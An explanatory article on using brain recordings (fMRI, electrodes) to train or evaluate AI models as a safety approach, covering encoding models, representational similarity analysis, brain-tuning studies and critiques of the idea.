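# Aligning AI models with brain data as an approach to AI safety

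## How an AI model is compared with a brain

Aligning AI models with brain data means training them on recordings of brain activity, or testing how closely their internal activity matches such recordings. Supporters expect this to make AI safer. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) sets out the idea at length as part of a research roadmap.

Either version needs a way to compare a brain with software. A brain and an artificial neural network both respond to an input with a pattern of internal activity. When a person sees a picture of a dog, some neurons in the visual areas of the brain fire more and others less. When a network receives the same picture, each of its units takes on a numerical value. In each case, the pattern is the system's representation of the picture. Researchers can read a network's representation exactly, unit by unit, at each of its layers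 (its successive stages of processing). They can't read a brain this completely, so in practice they compare the network's representation with whatever brain activity their recording instrument picks up.

### What the recordings contain

Most work on human brains uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures the oxygen level of the blood. That level rises in a part of the brain a few seconds after neurons there have been active. The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels. In *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023) used recordings with voxels 2.6 millimeters on a side and one scan every two seconds. *The Capacity of Thought* (2026) puts the number of voxels in a comparable scan at around 100,000. These recordings are coarse in both space and time. A voxel averages over tens of thousands of neurons, as Mineault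 and colleagues point out, and a storyteller says several words in two seconds.

Electrodes inside the skull record electrical activity directly and far faster. In people, surgeons implant them for medical reasons, such as in patients with epilepsy or in trials of brain-computer interfaces, so the recordings come from few people and from brain areas that suit the treatment. Such recordings are rare in the human visual cortex. They may be more common in speech areas, since work on speech prostheses gives researchers a reason to record there.

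In animals, researchers can record many single neurons at once. Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, used a microscope to record about 8,000 neurons at once in the visual cortex of awake mice. Electrode recordings from macaques cover fewer neurons. The macaque data sets that Mineault and colleagues list as having shaped vision networks contain between 102 and 458. Safety researchers face a trade-off, because the most detailed data come from animals looking at pictures, while language and moral judgment can be studied only in human recordings, most of which have lower resolution.

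### Agreement in representations and agreement in values

*Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025), a survey that first circulated in 2023, uses the term representational alignment for the extent to which the internal representations of two systems agree. In AI safety, "alignment" also has an older use, value alignment, which means that an AI system pursues what people want or ought to want. The two are easy to confuse, but systems can represent the world similarly and still have different goals. Two chess players, for example, may see the same threats and weak squares on the board while wanting opposite outcomes.

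Two networks with different representations can give identical answers, just as two sorting programs can use different procedures and return the same sorted list. Sucholutsky and colleagues conclude that representational alignment is neither necessary nor sufficient for matching outputs. They still consider the connection worth studying, because a system's representations constrain what it will learn to do. They suggest that human-like representations might at least prepare a model for more targeted work on its values, though this possible effect is not part of the definition of representational alignment.

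### Measuring, bridging, increasing

The same survey sorts research on representational alignment by its aim, and neuroscience supplies an example of each.

*Measuring* means finding out how similar two systems already are. In 2008 Kriegeskorte and colleagues showed the same pictures of objects to monkeys and people. They recorded activity in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, using electrodes in the monkeys and fMRI in the people. The two species represented the objects in similar ways.

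*Bridging* means putting two systems' representations into a shared space so they can be compared. O'Connell and Chun (2018) scanned people with fMRI as they viewed natural scenes. Because brains differ in shape and layout, the researchers used linear regression to translate each person's responses into the unit activity of an image-recognition network, which let them average across people. They then used the translated activity to compute a map of where people were likely to look in each scene, and checked it against the same people's eye movements.

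*Increasing* alignment means changing one system to make it more like the other. Khosla and Wehbe (2022) trained image networks to predict human fMRI responses in visual areas. The networks that learned to predict high-level areas could also classify images, and their measures of similarity between images agreed with people's judgments.

Training an AI model on brain data is an attempt to increase alignment. Evaluating a model against brain data measures the model without changing it. This evaluation might be a useful test even if training on brain data never helped, and the training might help even if the evaluation were a poor guide to safety.

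### Encoding models

Researchers most often compare a language model with a brain by using an encoding model, a regression that predicts recorded brain activity from the language model's internal activity. The study by Antonello and colleagues illustrates this method.

The researchers gave the brain and the model the same input. Three people each listened to about 95 podcast stories in a scanner, 20 hours in all, which gave about 33,000 measurements for every voxel. The language models received transcripts of the same stories, and the researchers saved the activity at each layer for each word. Because blood flow responds to brain activity with a delay, they paired each scan with the model's activity two, four, six and eight seconds earlier.

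Next they fit the regression, separately for each person, voxel and layer. The predicted response of a voxel is a weighted sum of the network's unit activities, and the fitting procedure has to find the weights. Ordinary regression would choose the weights that make the squared prediction errors as small as possible. That goes wrong when there are too many units to choose from. One of the larger models in the study has 9,216 units per layer, which with four time delays makes 36,864 predictors for 33,000 measurements, enough to fit pure noise. Ridge regression therefore minimizes a different quantity:

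squared prediction errors + penalty × squared weights

The penalty keeps the weights small and spreads them over units that carry similar information. Researchers usually choose the strength of the penalty by testing several values on recordings they have set aside.

The test comes on stories that played no part in the fitting. For each voxel, the researchers correlate the predicted response with the recorded one. A correlation of 1 would mean that the prediction rises and falls exactly with the recording, and 0 that the two are unrelated. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) uses the usual name for this number, the brain score. (Brain-Score, with capitals, is a public benchmark of this kind.)

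A brain score means little until one knows how high it could have gone. If a person hears the same story twice, the two recordings differ, and no model can predict the part that differs. The best score that the noise allows is the noise ceiling. Antonello and colleagues estimated it by playing one test story ten times and averaging the recordings. With N repeats,

noise ceiling = 1 / √(1 + noise / (N × signal))

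where "signal" is the variation in the recording that a perfect model could explain and "noise" the variation that it could not. Take an invented voxel with ten times as much noise as signal. After a single hearing the ceiling is about 0.30, and after ten it is about 0.71. A model that reaches a correlation of 0.35 on the ten-hearing average has got about half of what was available. Researchers often report that ratio, the raw score divided by the ceiling. There are other ways to get the ceiling: *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) estimates it from how well different people's recordings agree with one another.

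The score also depends on how much brain data went into the regression. In the study by Antonello and colleagues, using ten times as many training stories improved prediction by 122%. Making the language model ten times as large improved it by about 4.4%, and this gain levelled off at around 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Scores from data sets of different sizes are therefore hard to compare.

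### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) tests whether inputs that produce similar activity in one system also produce similar activity in another. For every pair of inputs, the researcher computes the distance between the two patterns of activity they produce, first in the brain and then in the network. A common choice of distance is 1 minus the correlation between the patterns. The result is the correlation between the brain's list of distances and the network's. Because the lists contain only distances, the researcher can compare them without a regression from artificial units to voxels, even if the numbers of units and voxels differ. Kriegeskorte and colleagues used RSA to compare electrode recordings from monkeys with brain scans of people.

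An invented example with three pictures shows the arithmetic. The dog and the car stand on a street, the wolf in snow.

| Pair | Brain | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog–wolf | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| dog–car | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| wolf–car | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Correlation with brain | | about 0.95 | about −0.75 |

The brain's activity patterns for the dog and the wolf are close together, and its pattern for the car is far from both. Model A has nearly the same arrangement. Model B groups pictures by their background, so it places the dog near the car, and its distances are negatively correlated with the brain's. Model B might still label all three pictures correctly, and then a test of its answers would not reveal the difference.

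A real study needs far more than three pairs, but the number of pairs grows quickly, and 100 pictures give 4,950. The result also depends on how the distances are compared. Kriegeskorte and colleagues correlated the ranks of the distances instead of the distances themselves, which would give 0.5 for Model A and −1 for Model B on the invented numbers. Noise is as much of a problem as it is for encoding models, and the remedy is similar. For instance, *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026) divides each person's RSA score by that person's noise ceiling and takes the best-matching layer as the model's result.

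Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which is related to RSA, also compares how two systems arrange the same inputs relative to one another, and gives a score of 1 when the arrangements are identical. These measures can give conflicting results for the same two systems, which is important to the skeptics' case.

### From a measure to a training signal

A neural network learns by reducing a number called the loss, which is high when the network does badly. Training adjusts the network's parameters in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss. To bring brain data in, researchers add a term:

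total loss = task loss + weight × brain-mismatch loss

The task loss measures the network's errors on its ordinary task, such as naming the object in a picture or predicting the next word of a text. The brain-mismatch loss is large when the network's representations differ from those recorded from the brain. It can use any of the measures above that changes smoothly with small changes in the network. Rank correlation does not, so it can be used to evaluate a network but not directly to train one in this way.

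The weight determines how much the brain data influence training when the two loss terms conflict. Suppose a change to the network would raise the task loss by 0.05 and lower the brain-mismatch loss by 0.10. With a weight of 1, the total loss falls by 0.05, so training favors the change. With a weight of 0.1, the total rises by 0.04, so training disfavors it. With a weight of zero, the brain data have no influence.

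Li and colleagues used this formula with brain data from mice. Their task loss measured errors in sorting small grayscale images into ten categories. For the mismatch, they took pairs of images the mice had seen and compared how similar the two images were in the network with how similar they were in the mouse brain. The penalty was the squared difference between these similarities after rescaling. The recordings were very noisy because the mice had seen most images only once, so the team trained a separate network to predict the neurons' responses and calculated the brain similarities from its cleaner predictions. They then trained the main network by alternating between a batch of images to classify and a batch of image pairs to match.

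The method is much the same for language. Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, trained small language models on 627 sentences for which fMRI recordings existed. The task loss was error in predicting the next word or word fragment, the mismatch was 1 minus CKA, and the weight was 1. The formula can also be used to make a model less similar to the brain. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes models trained to predict brain recordings worse while modeling language about as well as a comparison group, with a weight of 0.1 on the language term and 10 on the brain term. Such weights are not comparable across studies because the losses they multiply are on different scales.

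Neural data augmentation adds the brain term to ordinary task training, as Li and colleagues did. Brain-tuning further trains an already trained model so that its internal activity better predicts brain recordings. Training can also omit the task term, as when Khosla and Wehbe trained networks on fMRI responses alone.

### The research community

Since 2024, researchers who make these comparisons have met regularly at Re-Align, a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences. It brings together researchers in machine learning, neuroscience and cognitive science. The organizers of the first meeting, in Vienna, asked how to measure representational alignment and how it relates to value alignment, according to Re-Align's *ICLR 2024 Workshop on Representational Alignment* (2024). The second meeting, in Singapore, focused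 on when and why systems come to have aligned representations and how people can influence this, according to Re-Align's *ICLR 2025 Workshop on Representational Alignment* (2025). It included a hackathon on the competing measures of alignment.

ICLR's *Representational Alignment (Re^4-Align)* (2026) reports that its organizers counted 303 related papers among the submissions to ICLR 2024, 443 for 2025 and 688 for 2026, an average rise of 51% a year. The counts cover the whole topic, including comparisons between one AI model and another, so research on brain data for safety can be only part of the total. They also don't show whether the topic's share of all submissions has risen.

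The organizers of the Re-Align workshop had mostly asked how to measure representational alignment, but in April 2026 they turned to what it makes possible. Re-Align's *ICLR 2026 Workshop on Representational Alignment* (2026) describes this change and announces a shared challenge for comparing measures. The organizers chose two topics, downstream behavior and neural control. Downstream behavior concerns whether people can steer when and how a model applies its knowledge. Neural control concerns when representational alignment lets someone intervene on what a system does, which the organizers linked to engineering safer, steerable models.

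## The case for brain data as a safety tool

The fullest statement of the case is the roadmap by Mineault and thirteen colleagues. The Amaranth Foundation, a philanthropy that funds longevity and neuroscience research, released it in November 2024. It is written partly for funders of AI safety research, and several of its recommendations are for more spending on brain-recording tools, a field close to the foundation's own.

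They evaluated seven proposals: reverse-engineering the senses, simulating whole animals with brains and bodies, simulating brains in biophysical detail, building better cognitive architectures, fine-tuning AI systems on brain data, inferring the brain's loss and reward functions, and using neuroscience methods to interpret AI systems. A revision in April 2025 added an eighth, by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They describe many of the proposals as embryonic.

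Mineault and colleagues sort safety problems into three categories that the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2018. Robustness means that a system responds safely to unexpected inputs. Specification means that it does what its designers intended, without exploiting loopholes in what they wrote. Assurance means that people can check that it works as intended. They list fine-tuning on brain data under specification and robustness. Testing a model against brain data would belong under assurance, but none of the eight proposals is devoted to it.

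### Supervising the process

Behavior shows what people decide, but much less about how they decide it. A model trained only on behavior can learn to produce the same outputs by a shortcut. Zador gives the example of an image network that has learned to identify animals by their usual backgrounds, and so calls a cow on a beach a camel.

One existing remedy is process supervision, in which developers train a model on the steps toward an answer as well as on the answer. It has improved mathematical reasoning in language models. But good records of human reasoning are expensive to collect, and people often can't say how they reached a judgment. Mineault and colleagues therefore suggest taking the record from the brain, which they call brain-informed process supervision. They see four kinds of case in which it might supply what ordinary labels can't:

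- The judgment is hard to label, as with moral questions, complex emotions and long-term decisions.
- People can do the task but can't explain or demonstrate how, as when a driver avoids an accident.
- The process is itself the target, as in planning over many steps.
- What matters is a hidden state and whether it fits the behavior, as with intent, malice, deceit or sycophancy.

One proposal is to use brain data to train a reasoning model. Researchers would record people's brain activity as they solve hard problems, then train a language model to generate hidden "brain tokens" that match the recordings. The model would use those tokens to write its answer, much as current models write out private reasoning before answering.

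In *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, Donoso (2026) defines B as everything a person's brain does over time, A as the person's observable actions, and B\* as the part of B that a recording captures. All voluntary actions originate in the brain, so A reflects only part of B. The argument for brain data holds only if B\* includes something useful that A leaves out. Donoso presents this as a hypothesis and notes that activity in a brain region doesn't by itself reveal which mental process is under way.

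The last of the four cases is the most attractive for safety and the hardest to make work. A recording of someone lying might show how that person's brain represents a lie. A model trained to match the recording might come to represent lies in a similar way, and a monitor could perhaps detect that representation. This training would not make the model more inclined to be honest.

### Borrowing the brain's robustness

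An attacker can alter a photograph of a chihuahua so slightly that nobody notices, and an image network will confidently label it a microwave. Mineault and colleagues give this example and point out that language models and superhuman Go programs have similar weaknesses. Engineers can make a network more robust by training it on such attacks, but this takes a lot of computing power. They report that the most robust networks for small images took as much as GPT-3.5 and were still less robust than people, and that matching people on larger photographs would take several orders of magnitude more than GPT-4.

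One explanation is that images contain both robust and fragile features. Both kinds predict the right label on familiar images, but the fragile ones stop doing so when the images change. Fragile features are far more numerous, so ordinary training picks up many of them. On this account, evolution selected senses that work across a huge range of real conditions, so brains rely mostly on robust features. If researchers make a network's representations more like a brain's, the network may come to rely on those features too.

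Humans have an advantage over networks on adversarial examples partly by definition, since an alteration counts as adversarial only if it doesn't fool people. A network that shared human vision exactly would be immune to such attacks. One that shared it partly might still have many fragile features, and the argument doesn't establish how close the match must be. Unfamiliar situations are a better test of the idea because they aren't defined by what people can handle. A self-driving car may one day encounter a child running into the street in a snowstorm next to a broken traffic light, and developers can't collect training data for every such combination.

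### Learning values through shared concepts

The last argument is about how broadly an AI generalizes a lesson. Suppose a household robot steals candy and its owner scolds it. The owner wants it to learn not to steal a wallet either. That depends on whether the robot treats the two acts as similar.

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, worked this out for a learner that predicts the score of a new action from its similarity to actions it already knows. With two known actions, and some simplifying assumptions, the prediction is

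predicted score = s × (y₁ + y₂) / (1 + k)

where y₁ and y₂ are the known scores, s is the similarity of the new action to each known one, and k is the similarity of the known ones to each other. Take two thefts that people score at −2 and −3, with k at 0.5. If the learner shares the human view that a new theft resembles them, with s at 0.6, it predicts −2. If it sees little resemblance and puts s at 0.1, it predicts about −0.3, which is nearly harmless. An error of the same size in k, from 0.5 to 0, would move the prediction only to −3. Wynn and colleagues likewise found that errors about how new actions relate to old ones do the most damage.

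They then tried it with people's actual judgments. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office, and had people rate how moral each one was from 0 to 100 and how similar the actions were. They also took similarities between the same actions from 16 text-embedding models, which turn sentences into lists of numbers, and from four GPT models. They gave each set of similarities to a simple learning program, which made 1,000 choices among 25 of the actions, picking from ten at a time and receiving a score after each choice. It then had to choose among the other 25 without further feedback.

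Over 100 runs per model, the programs with more human-like similarities earned higher scores and chose fewer actions rated below 50, both while learning and on the new actions. Wynn and colleagues repeated the experiment for ten kinds of judgment, including fairness and honesty, using the average of 20 raters. The benefit held for all but one, the difficulty of an action, where alignment made no significant difference on new actions. As a control, they rewarded the program for the number of characters in the description, and human-like similarities were no longer the best choice. So the benefit seems to come from the fit between human concepts and human values. But the experiment used only 50 actions, rated by English speakers in the United States, and the program couldn't revise its concepts as it learned.

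A related study suggests that the relation between alignment and learning isn't a straight line. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, imagined a teacher who describes a new object only by answering questions of the form "is it closer to this or to that?" The student interprets each answer using its own representations. If the two disagree on a fraction e of such comparisons, each answer carries at most

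1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

bits of useful information. At 10% disagreement that is about 0.53 bits, so the student needs roughly two answers per bit. At 30% it needs more than eight, and at 50% the answers are worthless. Beyond 50% they become useful again, because a student who is usually wrong can reverse what it hears. The theory therefore predicts a U-shape, with the slowest learning in the middle.

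Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested this on 491 image networks, using more than 425,000 similarity judgments from about 1,200 people. The networks had to learn new categories from between 1 and 80 examples each. Those with high or low alignment did better than those in between, even after the researchers corrected for how well each network performed on its original task. The highly aligned networks also did better on photographs that fool most networks and on sketches and paintings of familiar objects. The study compared existing networks without altering their alignment, so some other difference between them could explain the results. The success of networks with low alignment also weakens the safety argument, because it means that a model can learn quickly from people without sharing their concepts.

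Both studies used people's similarity judgments rather than brain recordings, and the GPT models were also compared using ratings they gave when asked. The results are evidence for giving AI human-like concepts, but they also suggest that researchers can identify those concepts by asking questions. Mineault and colleagues accept that brain data would have to either reveal something that behavior can't or provide more information for the money. Behavioral data currently provide more information for the money, so the argument for brain data depends heavily on the hard-to-label cases.

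### Brain similarity as a test

The case for testing models with brain data rests on fewer assumptions than the case for training them on it, because a test only has to reveal something about a model. A developer could compute a finished model's brain score or RSA score and investigate if the result was unusually low, even if all the model's answers were correct. The same recordings could also be used to test every model, whereas training requires enough data to change a model.

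Wynn and colleagues propose human alignment as a criterion for choosing architectures, training data and settings. Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues, in their survey of representational alignment, think it could help researchers find out why a system's outputs differ from people's. The roadmap recommends new benchmarks for human-like representations.

The test is useful for safety only if models with low scores tend to behave unsafely. Wynn and colleagues found such a link for similarity ratings in their small experiment, but that doesn't establish one for brain scores. The score will also become less useful as a warning if developers select or train models for brain similarity, because those models will tend to score well whether or not they are safe.

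### Similar representations, different behavior

The most direct objection is that safety depends on what a system does, and Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues concede that representational alignment is neither necessary nor sufficient for similar behavior. Two systems can process an input similarly at first, then diverge in later stages and produce different outputs. The usual measures may miss the difference because they give most weight to whatever changes the activity most, and a faint signal can affect the output just as much. A model could match people closely overall but differ in a small component that determines whether it tells the truth.

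They reply that representations still constrain what a system learns to do, and that what it learns also reshapes its representations. They recommend representational alignment as a complement to more direct work on behavior. That seems reasonable, but it is a weaker claim than saying brain data can instill human values.

### Copying the good parts of people

People also wage war, deceive one another and favor their own group, and an AI system that closely resembled them might do the same. Mineault and colleagues raise this objection. They add that copying an admirable person such as Gandhi wouldn't resolve the problem, because a copy with small errors or different experiences could behave quite differently. In their summary of the roadmap, they propose copying the robustness of human perception and the capacity for cooperation and for understanding other minds, but not the known flaws.

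Researchers can already select in this way to some extent for perception, because they know roughly which brain areas handle vision and can train a network on recordings from those areas alone. Social traits such as cooperation are much harder, and there is no method yet for copying them selectively. It isn't clear how to separate a person's willingness to cooperate from their favoritism in a brain scan, and an understanding of other minds can be used to deceive people as well as to help them. One early attempt to fine-tune language models on brain recordings of moral decisions had no effect. The roadmap calls it "very difficult to forecast" which properties of the brain matter most for safety.

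Someone also has to decide whose brains to record. Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that this choice could introduce unintended biases.

### Rewards instead of representations

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, more specifically proposes copying the innate drives behind human social and moral intuitions. In his blog series, as summarized by Mineault and colleagues, Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which includes the neocortex, makes up about 96% of the brain and acquires its representations from scratch during life. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely fixed by the genes and supplies the rewards that guide learning. Byrnes thinks an adult's learned representations are too complex to understand directly, so researchers should instead work out the innate drives, "make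 some edits, and then install" them in AI systems.

If Byrnes is right, matching a language model to activity in the cortex, as much of the work on brain alignment does, would copy some of what a person has learned but leave out the drives that made the person care about it.

The roadmap makes a similar proposal, noting that many human drives are homeostatic, meaning they weaken as they are satisfied. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips turns the whole world into paperclips. An AI with homeostatic drives would find each additional paperclip less rewarding and would probably stop well before that.

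Finding the brain's reward function is another matter. One route starts from dopamine neurons, which signal the gap between expected and actual reward. In the standard model,

reward = prediction error + value of the present state − discounted value of the next state

so a researcher who could measure the error and estimate the values could solve for the reward. In songbirds, dopamine neurons become more active when a bird's practice song comes out better than expected, judged against its memory of a tutor's song. This shows that reward circuits can use a learned standard. But human rewards have many components and change over a lifetime, and the ones that would matter most for safety, such as affection and social recognition, are among the least understood.

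Even a correct reward function might fall short of human values. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) criticizes the usual practice of inferring a single reward function from behavior, arguing that values form a hierarchy and that a single number discards its structure. Byrnes's proposal partly avoids this problem because it treats the brain as having many separate reward signals, but someone would still have to explain how drives develop into principles.

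Donoso would combine the two targets by scanning several regions involved in valuation at once, including the ventral striatum and the amygdala. Some of these regions respond automatically, so they might reveal preferences that people's ratings leave out. Zador's addition to the roadmap, which needs no brain recordings, is to train AI through stages that resemble evolution, from movement to social life. The hope is that shared foundations will make AI systems as compatible with people as dogs are.

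### Safety or capability

Brain data might make AI more capable as well as safer, and more capable systems can do more harm. The roadmap's table lists the benefits of fine-tuning on brain data as better generalization and better learning from few examples. Both would make a system more useful for almost any purpose. For example, the ability to cope with unfamiliar surroundings makes a drone safer when its task is harmless, but it would also make a drone with a harmful task more dangerous.

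Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that research combining neuroscience and AI has mostly aimed at capability, but they argue that it could offer a "differential path" that advances safety more than capability. They say they favored proposals that would help safety without drastically raising capability, and they want safety mechanisms in place before more advanced systems arrive. In a conference talk, Mineault linked this approach to the idea of speeding up technologies that favor defense over attack. Mineault and colleagues also argue that the research would benefit neuroscience and medicine even if it did little for AI safety.

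Some work from 2026 shifts the emphasis from safety back to capability. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that the US National Science Foundation convened in August 2025. It organizes its case around three fundamental gaps in what current AI can do, though its open questions include how to design robots that are certifiably safe. Donoso proposes training general-purpose models directly on human brain data, alongside text and other ordinary data. Because brain recordings are scarce, the plan is to use them for a few valuable training steps, through "reinforcement learning from human brain" and "chain of thought from human brain". Its goals include better alignment with human values, more robust perception, stronger planning and fewer invented facts.

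The differential reply is more convincing for evaluating models, which doesn't change them, than for training them. For training, it is a prediction that researchers could test by checking whether models trained on brain data behave more safely than equally capable models trained without it.

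## What training on brain data has achieved

Researchers have trained AI models on brain recordings since at least 2018, and the models have often improved in some way. Only some of these experiments measured something relevant to safety. Those on vision usually did, because they tested robustness. Those on speech and language mostly measured how well a model predicts brain activity and handles sounds or grammar. The main experiment on moral judgment found no benefit.

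### Robustness in vision

The networks that Li and colleagues trained with mouse data did about as well as ordinary networks on clean images, but they kept much more of their accuracy on noisy images and were harder to fool with adversarial examples.

Other teams have since used data from macaques, whose vision is closer to that of people. *Distilling Neural Population Geometry into Transformers and GRUs for Motor Control* (2026), which extends the idea to arm movements, summarizes several of their results. Safarani and colleagues (2021) trained a network both to classify images and to predict responses in the macaque primary visual cortex, an early stage of visual processing. This made the network better at handling distorted images. Dapello and colleagues (2023) trained a network to match recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of six macaques. The network then behaved more like people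 and was more resistant to adversarial attacks. But these gains didn't extend to kinds of object missing from the brain data, which is a serious limit if the aim is to prepare a system for unexpected situations.

These experiments measured something relevant to safety, but *How Much is Brain Data Worth for Machine Learning?* (Pitkow, 2026) describes the improvements so far in performance and robustness as modest. It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the brain.

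One rival explanation is regularization, which means any constraint that keeps a network from fitting chance patterns in its training data. Federer and colleagues (2020) trained networks to classify objects while matching recordings from the monkey visual cortex. The networks recognized objects slightly better and tolerated more wrong labels in their training data. Performance also improved when the researchers used random data with the same statistical properties instead of the recordings. At least part of the benefit therefore didn't depend on how the monkeys' neurons had responded to particular pictures. Ying, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, likewise note that controls with shuffled brain data sometimes reproduce much of a reported gain, citing an experiment that used electrical recordings from the human scalp.

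In a follow-up to the mouse study, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed another explanation, that the brain data had taught the networks to rely more on low spatial frequencies, which are the broad patterns of light and dark in an image rather than its fine texture. Adversarial alterations are often in the fine texture. The researchers found the same reliance on low frequencies in robust networks that other teams had trained without brain data. They also found that blurring images before classification gave some protection against both attacks and ordinary corruption. If this accounts for most of the effect, engineers could get it by blurring images instead of using brain data.

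### A robust network in place of the brain

Mineault and colleagues ran a simulation to test how much representation matching could do with perfect recordings. They replaced the brain with an artificial network that was already robust, the teacher, and trained a second network, the student, to classify simple one-dimensional signals modeled on handwritten digits. They added a loss term, based on RSA, that pushed the similarities between the student's representations of different inputs toward those in the teacher. They then attacked the student by making small changes to its inputs.

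With the smallest training set, the results were:

| Training method | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 45% |
| Ordinary training plus matching the teacher | 62% |
| Adversarial training | 68% |

Matching the teacher gave about three-quarters of the gain from adversarial training, in which engineers train a network directly on attacks. Combining the two methods added at most one percentage point to adversarial training alone. That gain still has some value, because Mineault and colleagues estimate that another point of robustness can otherwise require about twice as much computing power. But it is far smaller than the gain over ordinary training.

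A second simulation used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs in ten categories. Matching the teacher again helped, but the benefit shrank as the researchers added noise to the teacher's activity, and with enough noise it disappeared. Real recordings are noisy, and one remedy is to replace them with a predictive network's cleaner output, as Li and colleagues did with mice. Mineault and colleagues call such a network a digital twin.

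The simulation doesn't set an upper limit on what a brain could contribute, because an artificial teacher can pass on only the kind of robustness that engineers already know how to produce, and a brain might have another kind. But Mineault and colleagues see "a rather narrow *direct* path" from neural data to robust networks, and are more hopeful about learning how the brain achieves robustness and using that to design new algorithms. They also criticize existing studies for mostly comparing brain-trained networks with ordinary ones. To assess their value for safety, brain-trained networks need to be compared with the best available defense.

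### Brain-tuning for speech

Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2025) introduced the term brain-tuning in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-Tuning*. They tuned speech models, which process sound directly, on fMRI recordings of people listening to stories. Speech models tend to predict brain activity largely through low-level features of sound. After brain-tuning, the models relied less on these features, predicted new recordings from language areas more accurately, and did better on tasks that involve meaning.

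Those models each learned from one person. *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (Moussa and Toneva, 2025) combined data from three people, each of whom had listened to about 16 hours of stories. The researchers mapped the three brains onto a common surface and selected about 30,000 voxels in areas for hearing and language. The model was trained to predict one scan from ten seconds of audio, first for one listener and then for the next. Training changed only a set of added parameters, equal to about 0.6% of the model's 90 million.

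To test the result, the researchers fit encoding models for people whose scans were not used in the tuning. The tuned model matched the original's best brain score with about a fifth as much data from a new person. With all the data, its score was up to 50% higher than the original's. The improvement also held for 16 people in a different data set who had heard a different story.

This is an advance for neuroscientists, who can now study a new person with much less scanning. The evidence that tuning on brain data makes a better speech model is weaker. Moussa and Toneva tested two abilities, identifying speech sounds and classifying sentences by phonetic type, and the tuned model was never worse than the original at either. With enough brain data, it matched but didn't clearly surpass a model tuned on the internal activity of Llama 2, a text model with seven billion parameters. Developers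 can therefore get these improvements from a text model without scanning anyone.

### Does tuning learn the brain or the scanner?

An fMRI recording reflects head movements, breathing and slow changes in blood flow as well as brain activity, so a model could improve its predictions by learning patterns that come from the recording method. *Fine-tuning Language Encoding Models on Slow fMRI Improves Prediction for Fast ECoG* (Vaidya, Antonello and Huth, 2026) provides a good test of this because it uses models fine-tuned on fMRI to predict ECoG, which is recorded from electrodes placed directly on the surface of the brain.

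Researchers tuned a speech model on fMRI from three people who had each listened to 18 to 20 hours of stories. They then froze the model and used its internal activity to predict electrode recordings from nine patients who had listened to a 30-minute podcast. Although the patients, the podcast and the recording method all differed from those used in tuning, tuning improved the predictions, most clearly in the auditory cortex. It also improved predictions of fluctuations too fast for fMRI to register. Tuning on more stories led to better predictions at 176 of the 219 electrodes that responded to language.

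Learning the quirks of a scanner wouldn't produce this pattern, so tuning evidently picks up something about how brains respond to speech. But tuning reduced the power of the prediction error by only 1.16% for slow fluctuations and 0.6% for faster ones. Some of that gain might come from extra training on spoken stories rather than from the brain data, because the comparison was with the original model.

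Ying and colleagues used a stricter control and much larger models. They tuned nine models that handle video, sound and text, with 4.7 billion to 104 billion parameters, on fMRI from four people watching the television series *Friends*. Every model improved, and in the one they studied most closely, the average correlation with held-out recordings rose from 0.291 to 0.326. The gain disappeared when they trained on scans shifted out of step with the episodes, so it depended on the match between what people saw and how their brains responded. The gain also held when the scanner changed. When the researchers left one person out of the tuning and refitted only the final regression for that person, 97% of the gain remained.

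Model size is therefore no longer an obstacle to brain-tuning. But Ying and colleagues measured only how well the models predict brain data, so it isn't known whether tuning made these large models safer or more capable.

### Making language models less like the brain

If similarity to the brain helps a language model, removing that similarity should make the model worse. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva tested this with three small models: BERT, GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter version of Llama. They used fMRI recordings from eight people reading a chapter of a Harry Potter novel and six people reading podcast stories.

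They attached a prediction layer to each model and trained it to predict the scans from the model's internal activity. They trained the model itself to produce activity that predicted the scans poorly, while preserving its ability to model language. This procedure might damage a model for reasons unrelated to the brain, so the researchers gave control models the same training with the scans in shuffled order. Shuffled scans don't correspond to the text, so there is no brain-related information to remove.

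Next they compared the two groups on more than 200 language data sets. For each, a simple classifier had to extract a linguistic property from the model's internal activity, such as a word's part of speech or whether a verb agreed with its subject. Across all the models and both sets of scans, the control group did better significantly more often than the group trained to be unlike the brain. The difference was clearest for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2 it narrowly missed significance on the Harry Potter data (p = 0.055), and on the podcast data the results were inconsistent.

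Merlin and Toneva included a participant's models in this comparison only if the training had significantly reduced brain alignment without affecting language modeling. For BERT on the Harry Potter data, that left six of the eight participants. This rule makes sense for studying what happens after brain-related information is removed, but the results describe only the cases where removal worked.

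The harm also has a more modest possible explanation. Brain activity during reading reflects the words being read, including their grammar and meaning. A model that loses whatever predicts this activity probably also loses some information about grammar and meaning, and so does worse on tests of them. On this explanation, brains and language models carry overlapping information about text, but a model could organize that information very differently from a brain and still use language well.

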